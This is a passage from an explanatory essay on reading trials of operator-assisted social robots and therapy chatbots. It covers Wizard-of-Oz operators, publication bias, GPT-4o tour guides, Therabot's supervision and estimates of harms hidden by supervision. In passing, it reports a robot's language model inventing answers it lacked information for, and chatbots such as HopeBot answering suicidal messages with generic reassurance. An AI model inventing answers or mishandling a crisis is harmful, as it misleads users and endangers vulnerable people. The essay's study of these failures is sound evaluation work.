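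Speech recognition was as poor as expected. The recogniser got 41% of the words wrong, and human readers judged 42% of the transcribed utterances incomprehensible or only partly understandable. Yet an operator working from these transcripts chose an adequate or acceptable reply for the robot in 96% of cases. Engwall and colleagues compared the operator with three kinds of software: fixed sequences of robot utterances, a general language model, and a statistical method that had learned from an operator's choices in earlier conversations. The statistical method did as well as the operator.

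This comparison is fairer to the machine than most because the operator had the same poor transcripts, so better hearing could not give the operator an advantage in choosing replies. For the same reason, the result does not apply to an operator who listens to the learners directly, as many hidden operators do. Engwall and colleagues evaluated how suitable individual replies were, not how much people learn in a complete session with the automatic robot.

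The robot's role in the conversation probably helped. A robot that leads can ask a new question even if it has understood only part of the last answer. Engwall and colleagues tested strategies that varied in how firmly the robot led and whether the talk was about the robot or the learners. The strategy hardly affected speech recognition but had a larger effect on how suitable the replies were. An operator may therefore be replaceable in one style of conversation but necessary in another, even with the same recogniser and users.

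In the favourable cases, as with SimSensei's automatic interviewer and the L2TOR lessons, the machine decides the topic and a misunderstanding rarely disrupts what comes next. ITSPOKE also controlled the conversation, but its adaptation depended on correctly judging a subtle quality of each answer, and removing the operator did more harm. More capable software may change this pattern. In one early comparison, *Walk-in Patient's Perspectives on Intake Chatbots* (Mariakakis, 2024), 33 clinic patients responded as well to a language-model interviewer as to one run by medical professionals.

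### The successors that nobody sees

These cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. A team that finds it cannot automate the operator's job may never build an autonomous version. If it builds one that works badly, it may fix the system before testing it on users, or test it and publish nothing. These gaps in the record would make automation look easier than it is.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that 100 teams run successful trials with a hidden operator. Sixty never build the automatic version, because they can't develop the missing software or they run out of money. Of the 40 that do, 20 get a system that works nearly as well as the operator and 20 get one that is much worse. The 20 teams with good results all publish them, but only five of the others do. In the published literature, 20 of 25 automatic versions work, or 80%. The share is 50% among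 all the automatic versions built, and only 20% of the original trials lead to one that works. A reader who wants to know whether a promising operator-run trial will lead to a working product needs the 20% figure, which is the hardest to observe.

Nobody has counted how many hidden-operator trials of social robots and tutors led to autonomous successors, though the number is probably much smaller than the number of trials. Researchers reported using the method iteratively in only about a quarter of the experiments that Riek reviewed. Many of the other trials were never meant to lead to a product, so their lack of a successor is not a failure. A fair count would start with trials whose researchers said at the time that they intended to automate the system.

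A different kind of selection makes removing the operator look more harmful than it is. Developers tend to automate whichever version did best in the operator-run trial, and the best of several results is usually partly due to luck. ITSPOKE's developers tested two adaptive strategies in 2007 and automated the one that worked. Its advantage would probably have shrunk somewhat in a second trial even if the operator had stayed. The operator-run group in the 2012 paper had a gain of 65%, which suggests that luck was not the whole explanation, but that group had no non-adaptive control of its own.

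Some disappointing results do get published. The ITSPOKE researchers published a trial with no effect, one with an effect in a subset, and one with no overall effect. The L2TOR researchers reported that their robot did no better than a tablet. Both were academic projects with funding for a series of studies, so they had reasons to report what happened at each stage. A company that abandons an automatic version has no obligation to report why, and M's low rate of automation became known only because the service was famous enough that journalists asked about it.

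## Whether language models have closed the gap

The automated successors described above used software built for one task, such as ITSPOKE's uncertainty detector. Since about 2023, researchers have been able to use a general-purpose language model in place of the operator in a conversation. In direct comparisons so far, models write replies about as well as operators do, but operators are better at adapting their words to the place and the people in it. Speech recognition also limits where a model can be tried.

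In an early comparison, *Wizard-of-Oz vs. GPT-4* (Vrins, Pruss and colleagues, 2024), 27 people brainstormed with the robot head Furhat under both an operator's control and GPT-4's, and rated how socially intelligent it seemed. A Bayesian analysis found "substantial" evidence of no difference. By the usual convention, this means the data were between three and ten times as likely if the two versions were equal as if they differed. This is stronger evidence of equality than a non-significant difference, which may only mean that the sample was too small. Participants tentatively preferred the GPT-4 version and could reliably tell which version was which.

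Brainstorming suits a language model because almost any relevant idea is welcome and a misunderstanding does little harm. *Social Robots as Creative Partners* (2026), which appears to analyse the same 27 people, also found the two versions equal in perceived creativity. But it found that people who considered themselves creative rated the robot higher when it used GPT-4, and it found no such link when the robot had a human operator. The model may therefore have worked better for some people than others despite the equal averages, though 27 people are too few to settle it.

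### Writing the reply

Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025), in *AI or Human?*, tested whether people could tell if a person or a language model was writing a robot's replies. Their robot, IVO, answered questions about a fictional university building and accepted a small package for delivery. A hidden person typed the replies for 17 participants, and GPT-4o mini wrote them for another 17. Both worked from the same document about the building, and the robot's voice and automatic movements were the same for both groups. After each of four interactions, participants judged whether a human or an AI was in control.

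Participants correctly told human from AI in 71 of 136 judgements (52%), which is no better than guessing, because they usually answered "AI" in both cases. They gave that answer in 53 of the 68 judgements about GPT-4o mini (78%) and 50 of the 68 about the human operators (74%), so the model mostly did not pass for a human. The operators had instructions to answer only from the document, which took away much of a person's advantage over a machine. They also wrote even more formally than the model, and some participants wondered whether someone had told them to imitate an AI.

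The model made no errors on questions that the document covered. Eight times in 64 interactions, it answered a question the document did not cover instead of admitting that it lacked the information. Hriscu and colleagues give no matching count of the operators' mistakes, so this figure does not show whether the model or the operators were more accurate. Ratings may not reflect such failures, because a visitor cannot check an invented answer on the spot.

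A model has a clearer advantage over an operator who works from a menu. For their ethical-dilemma conversations, Torubarova and colleagues used ChatGPT to draft the sentences behind the operators' buttons, then revised them by hand. The operators mostly chose which sentence to use and when. A model that writes a new sentence for each turn is not limited to prepared ones. *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) compared a model-driven robot with a scripted one, without an operator in either version. Participants complained that the scripted robot repeated itself, and that the model-driven one was slow and sometimes answered inappropriately. Overall usability did not differ significantly.

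These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, which are well behind those available at the end of 2026, so the results probably understate how well a current model would write. A better model helps less with the rest of the operator's job, which also depends on microphones, cameras and motors.

### A guided tour with and without GPT-4o

The largest of these comparisons, *A Comparative Study of Human-operated and AI-driven Guidance* (Guo, Mochizuki and colleagues, 2025), ran for 28 days at an aquarium in Osaka, where a wheeled robot called Teleco gave visitors a five-minute tour of three species of pufferfish. A remote operator did all the talking in 212 tours, through software that gave their voice the robot's tone, and GPT-4o wrote what the robot said in 65 others. An operator drove the robot in both versions, and the researchers did not tell visitors about the operator.

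| Visitors' ratings out of 7 | Operator spoke | GPT-4o spoke |
|---|---|---|
| Took an active part in the conversation | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Became more interested in the animals | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Satisfied with the conversation | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Robot's speech was informative | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Robot looked at the same things as the visitor | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Robot's actions suited the situation | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Robot's speech suited the situation | 6.1 | 5.3 |
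| Average of all 11 questions | 6.0 | 5.4 |

The operator scored higher than GPT-4o on every question, and the difference was significant for all but the first two in the table. GPT-4o kept visitors involved and interested, but it scored furthest below the operator on questions about the situation.

Visitors rated the robot's actions 0.7 points lower when GPT-4o was talking, even though a person controlled the actions in both versions. One likely reason is that an operator who both talks and drives can say "come here" while driving the robot towards the next tank, whereas an operator who only drives has to follow a conversation they aren't leading. Visitors who liked the talk less may also have rated the robot lower on everything.

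The comparison was not randomised. Speech recognition needed quiet, so the researchers ran the GPT-4o tours only when background noise was low. This probably raised GPT-4o's score, although visitors at quiet times may differ in other ways, such as being less rushed. The operator could also pause GPT-4o and correct it if it said something false. The 5.4 is therefore the score of a human-assisted system in favourable conditions, and a fully autonomous guide using the same software would probably have scored lower.

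Guo and colleagues conclude that expressions of empathy were the main difference between the two versions. They based this on a statistical model relating the robot's speech, the visitors' behaviour and the ratings. They had to assume which of these influenced which, so the explanation is plausible but untested. An experiment that made GPT-4o express more empathy and changed nothing else would test it.

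### Hearing

The aquarium's noise restriction shows how much speech recognition still limits a model. The operator could talk to visitors whenever the aquarium was open, while GPT-4o depended on a speech recogniser and took part in only 23% of the analysed tours.

*One Robot, Many Minds* (Garello, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case at a maritime museum in Genoa, where a humanoid guide used GPT-4o mini to hold conversations and decide where to drive. In a pilot, the robot approached passers-by, who spoke a variety of languages and were often tired after a long visit. For the main experiment, the researchers recruited and paid 34 Italian adults with an average age of about 30. The robot completed every tour without help from an operator. The tours lasted 19 minutes on average and covered between five and six of the seven exhibition areas.

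This is good evidence that a robot run by a language model can now work unaided for longer than many operator-run trials last. The evidence applies to rested adults who speak the robot's language and have agreed to take part. The pilot involved the museum's ordinary visitors, but it produced only informal feedback.

Results from these adults and from IVO's participants, who were between 18 and 64, don't show whether software now understands young children. L2TOR's designers had to move their lessons to a tablet because software recognized children's speech poorly. With families and classes, a system must also work out who is speaking and whether they are talking to the robot. It is safer to assume that an operator still recognizes such users' speech better until a trial reports the system's word error rate for them.

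### Taking turns

Operators are slow, as Torubarova and colleagues found, so one might expect a model to win easily here. The evidence is thin, partly because researchers have slowed models down on purpose. Hriscu and colleagues wanted GPT-4o mini to seem as slow as a person typing, so they added a pause before each reply:

delay in seconds = 1 + k × number of characters in the input

where k varied randomly around 0.3. An input of 40 characters would produce an average pause of 13 seconds. Participants chose "response too slow" as a reason for their judgement 53 times with the model and 37 times with the human operators. The complaints about the model were largely complaints about an imitation of a typist, and they are no guide to how fast the model could have answered.

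In a pilot, the operators had also tried speaking their replies. They typed instead because the software that turned their speech into text for the robot's voice made too many errors.

Besides answering quickly, a system has to recognise when a person has finished speaking and leave room for them to speak again. At the aquarium, GPT-4o's utterances lasted 8.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 for the operator's. Long utterances give visitors fewer chances to speak, and they matter more on a walking tour, where a fish may be out of sight before the robot finishes its sentence. *Social Robots as Creative Partners* also listed turn-taking among the main improvements it recommended, along with adaptability and non-verbal behaviour. A fair test would count how often a model-run robot interrupts people, as Torubarova and colleagues did for their operators.

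### Reading a room

People are no longer the only ones who can judge a social scene. Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared an older OpenAI model that accepts images with human judges, and found that it perceived social scenes much as they did (*GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*). A guide has a harder job because it has to notice that a child is bored or that a pushchair is blocking the view, and respond in time.

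In the aquarium's system, GPT-4o received much less visual information than the human operator. Visitors wore a small head-mounted camera, and a lighter model reduced its pictures to a one-sentence description of what the visitor was looking at. GPT-4o received that sentence with the transcript, while the operator saw the pictures themselves and a live view from the robot's chest. The operator's most typical phrases were directions such as "follow me", while GPT-4o more often invited questions. Guo and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's limited ability to guide people through the space. Inviting questions was a reasonable way to keep a conversation going, but it didn't help visitors find the fish.

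In a later paper from IVO's developers, *Human perception in social tasks*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell Zulueta (2026) similarly found that operators did better in tasks that needed spatial awareness and reasoning about the context. People preferred the model-run robot for tasks that needed quick access to a wide range of information. That robot had no visual input, so it differed from the operators in what it could see as well as in judgement. A good camera feed might close part of the gap, and operators would probably lose some of their lead if they worked without video.

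### Remembering and stopping

None of these conversations tested memory over weeks. The aquarium tours lasted about five or six minutes, and the Genoa tours were single visits. GPT-4o mini's instructions in Genoa included the conversation so far and a list of the areas already visited, which is enough for one tour. A tutor or companion has to recall what someone told it last month and judge whether it still holds. Operators have no obvious advantage here, since they forget things and may hand over to a colleague between sessions. Software that stores every conversation could well do better, but showing that would take a trial lasting weeks.

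Deciding when to end a tour is hard to automate. The Genoa robot stopped when the visitor asked it to or after 120 seconds without any interaction. Those rules are easy to check, but they don't detect when a polite visitor has lost interest but keeps following. Garello and colleagues cite an earlier museum robot whose visitors paid less attention after about the first two minutes of a guided tour. A human guide who noticed this could cut the tour short.

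Stopping also includes handing control to a person when something goes wrong, and researchers still tend to keep that decision for themselves. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), language models ran a robot's speech and actions while another model, the "Wizard Agent", watched for faults. It sent the experimenter a short summary of each error or warning, and the experimenter decided whether to take over. The researchers kept it from changing the robot's behaviour because its summaries could be wrong. The operator in such a trial has become a supervisor, and readers need a count of takeovers before they can attribute the results to the models alone.

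### Language models as stand-ins

A trial can overstate a future product even if no person helps, because the language model in it may be temporary. *Scarecrows in Oz* (Williams, Matuszek and colleagues, 2023) calls such a model a Scarecrow, after the character in Baum's novel who has no brain. Researchers plug it into a robot to fill a gap quickly so that they can study something else. For example, a team studying how robots should respond to rude orders might use a model to turn spoken sentences into the logical form that the robot's other software needs. Earlier teams might have given that job to a human operator.

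Williams and colleagues argue that a language model used as a stand-in needs its own reporting, as a hidden operator does. The inner workings of both are opaque, and both may behave differently the next time. A model can give different answers to the same request, and its behaviour can change between versions without users being able to see how. The risks also depend on what the model is used for. A model that writes free replies to users may produce something hateful or false, while one that only translates commands into a fixed notation has much less scope to do so. A statement that the robot "used GPT-4" does not tell readers which version was used, how much its answers varied or what role it had.

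They ask researchers to report the exact model and its setup, why they used it, the ethical risks and what they did about them, and the path to deployment. The last is the most useful for judging a trial. The paper should explain what would replace a stand-in model and what prevents that now or, if the model is meant to stay, how others would need to validate it.

The comparison between a language model and a hidden operator has limits, because another team can rerun a trial with the same model if it is still available, and a company can ship that model in its product but can rarely ship the operator. A trial of a complete system with a fixed model is direct evidence about that system. Williams and colleagues accept this, and do not count a model as a Scarecrow if it is the best available tool for the job and meets the researchers' needs. Their paper reflects the models of early 2023, when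 they thought that putting ChatGPT directly on a robot might be "a recipe for disaster". Better models have weakened that warning, but there is still a case for naming the version used, because a result from one model does not automatically hold for the next.

Their guidelines have since grown into a fuller set. Matuszek, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Guidelines for Large Language Models in Human–Robot Interaction*, put six questions to researchers:

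1. Which model, and which version?
2. Why a language model, and why this one?
3. How did the researchers evaluate it, separately or only as part of the whole system?
4. Is it a stand-in or part of a solution that they would deploy?
5. What does it do in the system, and how does it connect to the rest?
6. What are the ethical implications of using it in this way?

They also ask for the exact prompts and the dates on which the researchers used the model, since a provider may change a model's behaviour over time. In their sample answer, researchers testing an imaginary robot that helps someone assemble a toy use a version of GPT-4o on five days in December 2024. They plan to switch to a smaller model on the robot's own computer to save energy and protect privacy. Participants' ratings of how well the robot understood them would therefore apply to a model that no customer will use. The smaller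 model might do as well on such a narrow task, but someone would have to test it.

None of the six questions covers whether a person could correct the model. In the sample answer, the experimenters stand ready to intervene if a participant gives away sensitive information. Readers of a trial that combines a model with a supervisor therefore need both these questions and Riek's questions about the operator.

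### When an old trial understates a system

Once software can do part of the job better than a human operator, results from an old operator-run trial may underestimate how well a current system would perform. This is most likely if the operator had to use slow or clumsy equipment.

An invented example shows how the balance can tip. Suppose that a turn goes well only if the system hears the person correctly, gives a suitable reply and answers in time, and that these are independent. The chance of a good turn is then

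h × c × t

where h, c and t are the chances of success at hearing, choosing and timing.

| | Hearing | Choosing | Timing | Good turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with a menu | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 67% |
| Model, quiet room with adults | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 81% |
| Model, noisy class of young children | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 61% |

The old trial understates the model's performance by 14 percentage points in the quiet room and overstates it by six in the classroom, even if the operator did equally well in both. The old result is too pessimistic if the model recognizes at least 77% of turns correctly (0.67 / (0.97 × 0.90)), and too optimistic below that.

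If a tutoring robot taught children nothing in a 2015 trial, its defenders can argue that the operator was slow and that a modern language model would do better. This argument is a version of the appeal to future machines, except that it assumes the machine will be better than the operator instead of equal, and it needs similar support. It first needs evidence that the operator held the robot back, such as a log of long waits or a menu with no suitable reply. If the lesson itself was poor, a faster and more fluent robot would not fix it.

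Evidence that language models have closed the gap would include a trial in which a current system does the operator's whole job, including hearing and stopping, with people and surroundings like those of the old trial. Good written replies are not enough, and neither is success with paid adults in a quiet museum if the old trial took place in a primary school. The new trial also has to measure the same outcome. If the old one measured how much a tutor's pupils learned or how many replies were dangerous, the new one cannot substitute conversation ratings or reply speed.

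Even if the new system scores higher than the hidden operator did on the same test, some doubt remains when the trials are years apart, because people now have different expectations of a talking machine. Researchers can remove that doubt by running the operator's original set-up again alongside the new system. If the new system then does better, the old result understated what the system can now do for those users on that measure.

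## Reading trials of therapy chatbots and therapy robots

In most of the trials described so far, a person helped because the software could not yet do the whole job. Trials of therapy chatbots and therapy robots often also involve people because some participants may be in danger. Human help can make a treatment look both more effective and safer than it would be alone. These two effects need different checks because benefit is averaged over everyone in the trial. A few interventions therefore have a limited effect on the average, but they might prevent all of the serious harm.

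### A health coach with an operator

*The Use of Robots in the Workplace* (Lopes, Ferreira and Prada, 2023) compared a robot health coach with a human one. Employees of two Portuguese organisations chose to work on exercise, diet, smoking or stress, and had eight weekly video sessions of 20 to 30 minutes. Of the 56 who finished, 37 met with EMYS, a robot head that talks and makes facial expressions, and 19 met with a person.

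The participants believed that EMYS was autonomous, but a researcher chose its sentences from a prepared list during the coaching sessions. The research team also planned every session in advance to give each participant suitable feedback on the previous week.

| Average score out of 5 | Robot, before | Robot, after | Human, before | Human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity when working while ill | 3.19 | 3.73 | 3.12 | 2.82 |
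| Engagement with work | 4.21 | 4.12 | 3.87 | 4.05 |
| Mental well-being | 3.57 | 3.99 | 3.46 | 3.50 |

The robot group improved significantly in productivity and well-being, while the human group did not improve significantly on any measure. The well-being result is less certain than reported, because the published statistic for whether the two groups changed differently corresponds to a p-value of about .04, while the paper gives it as below .005. Only 43 of the 56 participants have productivity scores from before the programme.

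Lopes and colleagues concluded that using robots may not compromise people's health outcomes "even when there is no human interaction", and they recommended that managers embrace social robots. The trial did not test this, because a person chose what the robot said. Lopes and colleagues list the hidden operator as a weakness and call for studies of autonomous robots, but the abstract does not mention the operator. A manager who read only the abstract would assume the robot had done the coaching.

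The trial mainly tested whether it matters if a robot or a person delivers the coaching, because in both groups a person decided what to say and used closely matched sentences. The employees seem to have accepted coaching from the robot at least as well. Even this comparison may favour the robot, because a human coach who has to stick to a script can seem stilted, while few people expect a robot to speak freely. Everyone in the robot group was also meeting a social robot for the first time, and Lopes and colleagues accept that novelty may explain the result. An accurate summary would be that employees improved more when a researcher coached them through a robot than when a person used similar sentences.

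A pilot trial they cite, by Robinson and colleagues in 2020, is better evidence for the broader claim. Participants ate fewer high-calorie foods after a robot led them through a programme without any human involvement.

An operator can also supply the qualities that make a therapy robot seem caring. Rouaix, Retru-Chavastel and colleagues (2017), in *Affective and Engagement Issues in the Conception and Assessment*, gave nine hospital patients with dementia one session with a therapist alone and three in which a Nao robot assisted the therapist. The patients showed more positive emotion with the robot and liked those sessions better. The operator's control panel had buttons for calling a distracted patient by name, praising an effort, and saying "I can't do it" when a patient asked for something the robot could not do. The operator noticed when a patient's attention wandered, so the robot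 did not have to detect it. The result is evidence for a therapist working with an operated robot, and Rouaix and colleagues present it that way.

The same kind of help causes no confusion when it is the subject of the study. In *Crowd of Oz* (Abbas, Khan and colleagues, 2020), up to eight online workers at a time supplied the words of a Pepper robot coaching a stressed student, played by an actress. Two psychologists judged the coaching satisfactory. The researchers credited it to the crowd and asked how many workers were needed for quick and sensible replies.

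### Guidance and contact

Digital therapies also differ in how much a person is involved. In guided therapy, a person supports the user, for example with regular messages or calls, while in unguided or self-guided therapy the user has only the software. "Blended care" combines a digital programme with care from a professional.

In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its digital health advisory committee about therapy devices built on generative AI. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Caroline Pearson presented the Peterson Health Technology Institute's reviews of the published evidence. The reviews had found both self-guided and blended programmes effective for people with mild to moderate depression or anxiety who were not receiving other treatment.

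Guidance may still add something, because two programmes can each do better than a control group and still differ considerably from each other. Estimating that difference fairly requires trials that randomly assign people to the same programme with and without a guide. John Torous, a committee member, objected that many of the studies had compared the programme with a waiting list or another inactive control, and Pearson agreed that this was a problem.

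The institute also found that self-guided programmes generally save money, while blended care increases total spending. A company that has tested a guided programme therefore has a financial reason to sell an unguided one, and a buyer should check which version produced the results.

Older chatbots provide some direct evidence of what software can do alone. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies of chatbots based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The chatbots consistently reduced depression in the short term, but results for anxiety were mixed. In the first randomised trial of such a chatbot, students who used the fully automated Woebot for two weeks became moderately less depressed than students who received only information,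 by about 0.44 standard deviations. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

Human contact can also increase the benefit even without therapy, because it keeps people using the programme. Patricia Areán, who has run clinical trials of digital mental health tools, told the committee that engagement is higher with some human contact, and that incentives also help. Bradley Karlin of the US research agency ARPA-H said that insurers worry about the extremely low sustained use of most digital tools. Trials typically include screening, reminders and repeated questionnaires, while an app downloaded from an app store may have none of these.

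If a share u of people use a programme enough to benefit, and it improves their symptoms by e points on average, then

average benefit = u × e

Suppose e is five points. In a trial where contact with researchers keeps 90% of people using the programme, the average benefit is 4.5 points. If only 30% keep using it once it is on sale, the average benefit falls to 1.5 points, although the software is unchanged. This assumes that people who stop early gain nothing and that everyone else gains e.

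Giving the control group the same amount of contact accounts for any comfort people get from the contact itself. But the contact can still increase the difference between the groups, because only the treatment group has a programme to keep using.

### Therabot

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) is the best-known trial of a therapy chatbot built on a language model. The chatbot, Therabot, came from Dartmouth College, where experts had written example conversations to train it. The researchers recruited 210 US adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

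| Average change in symptoms | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9 questionnaire) | −6.1 | −2.6 | −7.9 | −4.2 |
| Anxiety (GAD-Q-IV questionnaire) | −2.3 | −0.1 | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| Weight concerns (scale of 0 to 100) | −9.8 | −1.7 | −10.2 | −3.7 |

All six differences between the groups were statistically significant. Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), reported that depression symptoms among Therabot's users fell by an average of 51% from their level before the trial. People on the waiting list also improved, by more than half as many points as Therabot's users over eight weeks, so much of the reduction would probably have happened without the chatbot.

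National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a critical summary of the Therabot trial, explains that trained staff read all of Therabot's replies after they were sent and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, told the FDA's committee that this happened in near real time. Software also screened for signs of a crisis and offered emergency contacts, and people assessed the risk when necessary.

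Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff intervened about once for every thousand messages.

The interventions are unlikely to explain most of the benefit. Of the 210 participants, 142 had major depression, probably about 72 of them in the Therabot group. Over four weeks, Therabot's users improved by 3.5 points more than the waiting list on the depression questionnaire (scored from 0 to 27). If all 28 interventions went to different people among those 72, each would have had to lower that person's score by nine points (3.5 × 72 / 28) to account for the whole difference. That is more than the group's average improvement from all causes.

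Staff may have helped in ways this calculation leaves out. People who know that clinicians are reading their messages may feel cared for and write more often or more openly. The average user spent more than six hours with the app, and 95% of the group used it at least once. Taking part in a supervised trial may have raised both figures.

A treatment also looks better when it is compared with a waiting list. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, who was not involved in the trial, suggested that being told to wait might have a negative effect. His comments appear in a Medscape article reposted as Awesome Capital's *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025). He considered the supervision a very important caveat. The trial did not simply turn patients over to a chatbot, he said, but readers might be tempted to conclude that this can be done.

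The Therabot trial is good evidence that the supervised chatbot helps more than waiting, and reasonable evidence that most of that help came from the software. It is much weaker evidence about safety without staff, because no group used the chatbot unsupervised. The DREAM trial of a supervised robot had the same limitation.

### What the 28 interventions reveal

Staff read the replies after delivery, so the 13 corrections were all for bad replies that participants had received. This makes the corrections better evidence about the chatbot than a count of harms would be. There were about 12 corrections per 100 participants, with a 95% confidence interval of about seven to 21 per 100 if the corrections were independent of one another.

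The 15 safety interventions are harder to interpret because staff stepped in when a participant seemed to be in danger, whether or not Therabot had failed. In some cases Therabot may have responded well, and staff may have called only as a precaution. In others, the participant might have come to harm without the call. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know what Therabot had already said and whether its crisis detector had flagged the risk.

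These cases arose even though the trial had tried to keep out the people most at risk. Its exclusion criteria covered suicidal thoughts, mania and psychosis, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Such problems would probably be more common in a product open to everyone.

Supervisors can stop a dangerous reply if they approve each one before delivery, but if they read it afterwards they can only limit the consequences. According to Dartmouth's announcement, use sometimes rose in the middle of the night, when a reply that staff would correct within minutes at noon might go uncorrected for hours unless someone is on duty.

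### Correcting for prevented harms

When a trial reports few harms or none, a simple correction shows how much the supervision could be hiding. Let c be the share of harms that supervisors prevent. Participants then experience only the remaining share, 1 − c, so

rate without supervision = observed rate / (1 − c)

If 2% of participants come to harm and supervisors prevent half of all harms, the unsupervised rate is 4%.

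With no harms at all, the formula gives zero whatever the value of c, so the calculation has to start from the highest rate that the trial can reasonably rule out. Suppose that each of n participants has the same chance p of coming to harm. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

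For 100 participants, the limit is about 3%. If supervisors prevented 80% of harms, the limit for the unsupervised system is 3% / 0.2, or about 15%.

| Share of harms prevented | Upper limit without supervision, after no harms in 100 people | Participants needed, with no harms, to bring it down to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 100 |
| 50% | 6% | 200 |
| 80% | 15% | 500 |
| 90% | 30% | 1,000 |
| 95% | 59% | 2,000 |

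A limit of 15% means that a trial of this size cannot rule out the chatbot harming as many as 15% of its users, though the true rate could be close to zero.

The calculation assumes that c is known, but c usually has to be guessed, and the table shows how much the result depends on the guess. The calculation also assumes that harms to different participants are independent and that researchers found every harm that occurred. Deaths and hospital admissions are fairly easy to find if someone follows up every participant, but it is much harder to detect that a person has stopped seeing friends because the chatbot has become a substitute.

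For the correction to be accurate, people must also use the chatbot in the same way whether or not anyone is watching, and future users must resemble the participants. If people hide suicidal thoughts because they know staff are reading, the trial will contain fewer crises than ordinary use, and the correction will be too small.

*AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma* (2025) tested an AI guide that led people through a procedure meant to reduce unwanted memories. Researchers read all the conversations afterwards and found no harmful or offensive content. If this covered only the 72 people who answered the survey about the guide, the upper limit on the share of users receiving such content would be about 4%. This limit needs no correction for supervision if nobody screened replies during the conversations, because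 reading a log later cannot change what the guide said. But the limit would not carry over to open conversations with people in crisis, because the guide had a narrow task and the trauma was experimental.

Intervention counts are more informative than harm counts because they record the events that supervision would otherwise hide. If a share q of the interventions prevented a harm, then

harms without supervision = observed harms + q × number of interventions

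For Therabot's 13 corrections, a q of 0.1 would mean about one extra harm among the 106 users, and a q of 0.5 would mean six or seven. Nobody knows the true value of q, but clinicians can estimate it by reading the 13 conversations. They have no similar material for estimating c when a trial publishes only that no one came to harm.

These counts are also imperfect, because cautious staff raise them by stepping in when no harm would have followed, and tired staff lower them by missing problems. A log is therefore most useful if it records why staff intervened each time, what the chatbot had said, how long the reply went uncorrected and how serious the consequences were likely to be. Such logs are rare. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that only two of 21 studies of generative mental health chatbots formally monitored adverse events, and none of the 21 defined what an adverse event was.

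### Why supervision should stay

Participants still need protection. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said that its staff had to be ready to intervene, possibly immediately, if someone expressed suicidal thoughts or the software responded badly. He thought no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. A researcher who watched a participant describe a suicide plan and did nothing, to get a cleaner measurement, would be treating that person only as a means of testing the software.

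Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a chatbot that also failed in this way. HopeBot, which screened people for depression, answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance when it should have directed the user to emergency care.

A critic could reply that supervised trials protect only the few hundred volunteers who take part. Many people already use chatbots for psychological support without supervision. In one survey of US adults who reported a mental health condition and had used language models, nearly half had used them for this purpose. If ethics committees allow only supervised trials, unsupervised use may never be tested, even though that is how most people use these systems.

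The gap raised in the objection is real, but researchers don't have to withdraw protection from patients to address it. They can keep the supervision, log it, and claim only what they tested. They can also study the unsupervised chatbot with simulated users, who cannot be harmed. Researchers from MIT described this approach to the FDA's committee. They used invented personas to test unusual and dangerous situations in a laboratory. If both kinds of evidence are good, researchers can consider withdrawing the supervision in stages.

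Tests without patients are already informative. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) tested five commercial therapy chatbots on the same difficult prompts, with no staff to correct the answers. Only about half of the answers were appropriate. Noni, the only chatbot from a platform devoted to therapy, did worst, at about 40%. Jacobson said that more than 90% of an early Therabot's responses had been consistent with good practice, but the two figures are not comparable because the commercial chatbots were tested on difficult cases. That test also used few prompts, and newer models may do better.

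A more recent audit, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), covered 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Its scripted users mentioned suicidal thoughts and then declined the suggestion to seek help, which is a good test because many real conversations will continue after the first mention of a crisis line. The researchers tested two consecutive versions of five of the chatbots to check whether an update had changed their behaviour. They used the models through a programming interface and gave them no hidden instructions. This rules out human help, but it also leaves out any safeguards that a company may add to its app. A complete assessment would run the same scripts on the finished product.

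### Who supervises the newer systems

The amount of supervision varies so much that the term "human in the loop" gives little information by itself. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) compares several medical chatbots. A physician must rate every reply by Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan, within 15 minutes. Hippocratic AI's systems handle only low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks and hand over to nurses. The older Babylon system worked autonomously, which led to concerns about misdiagnosis.

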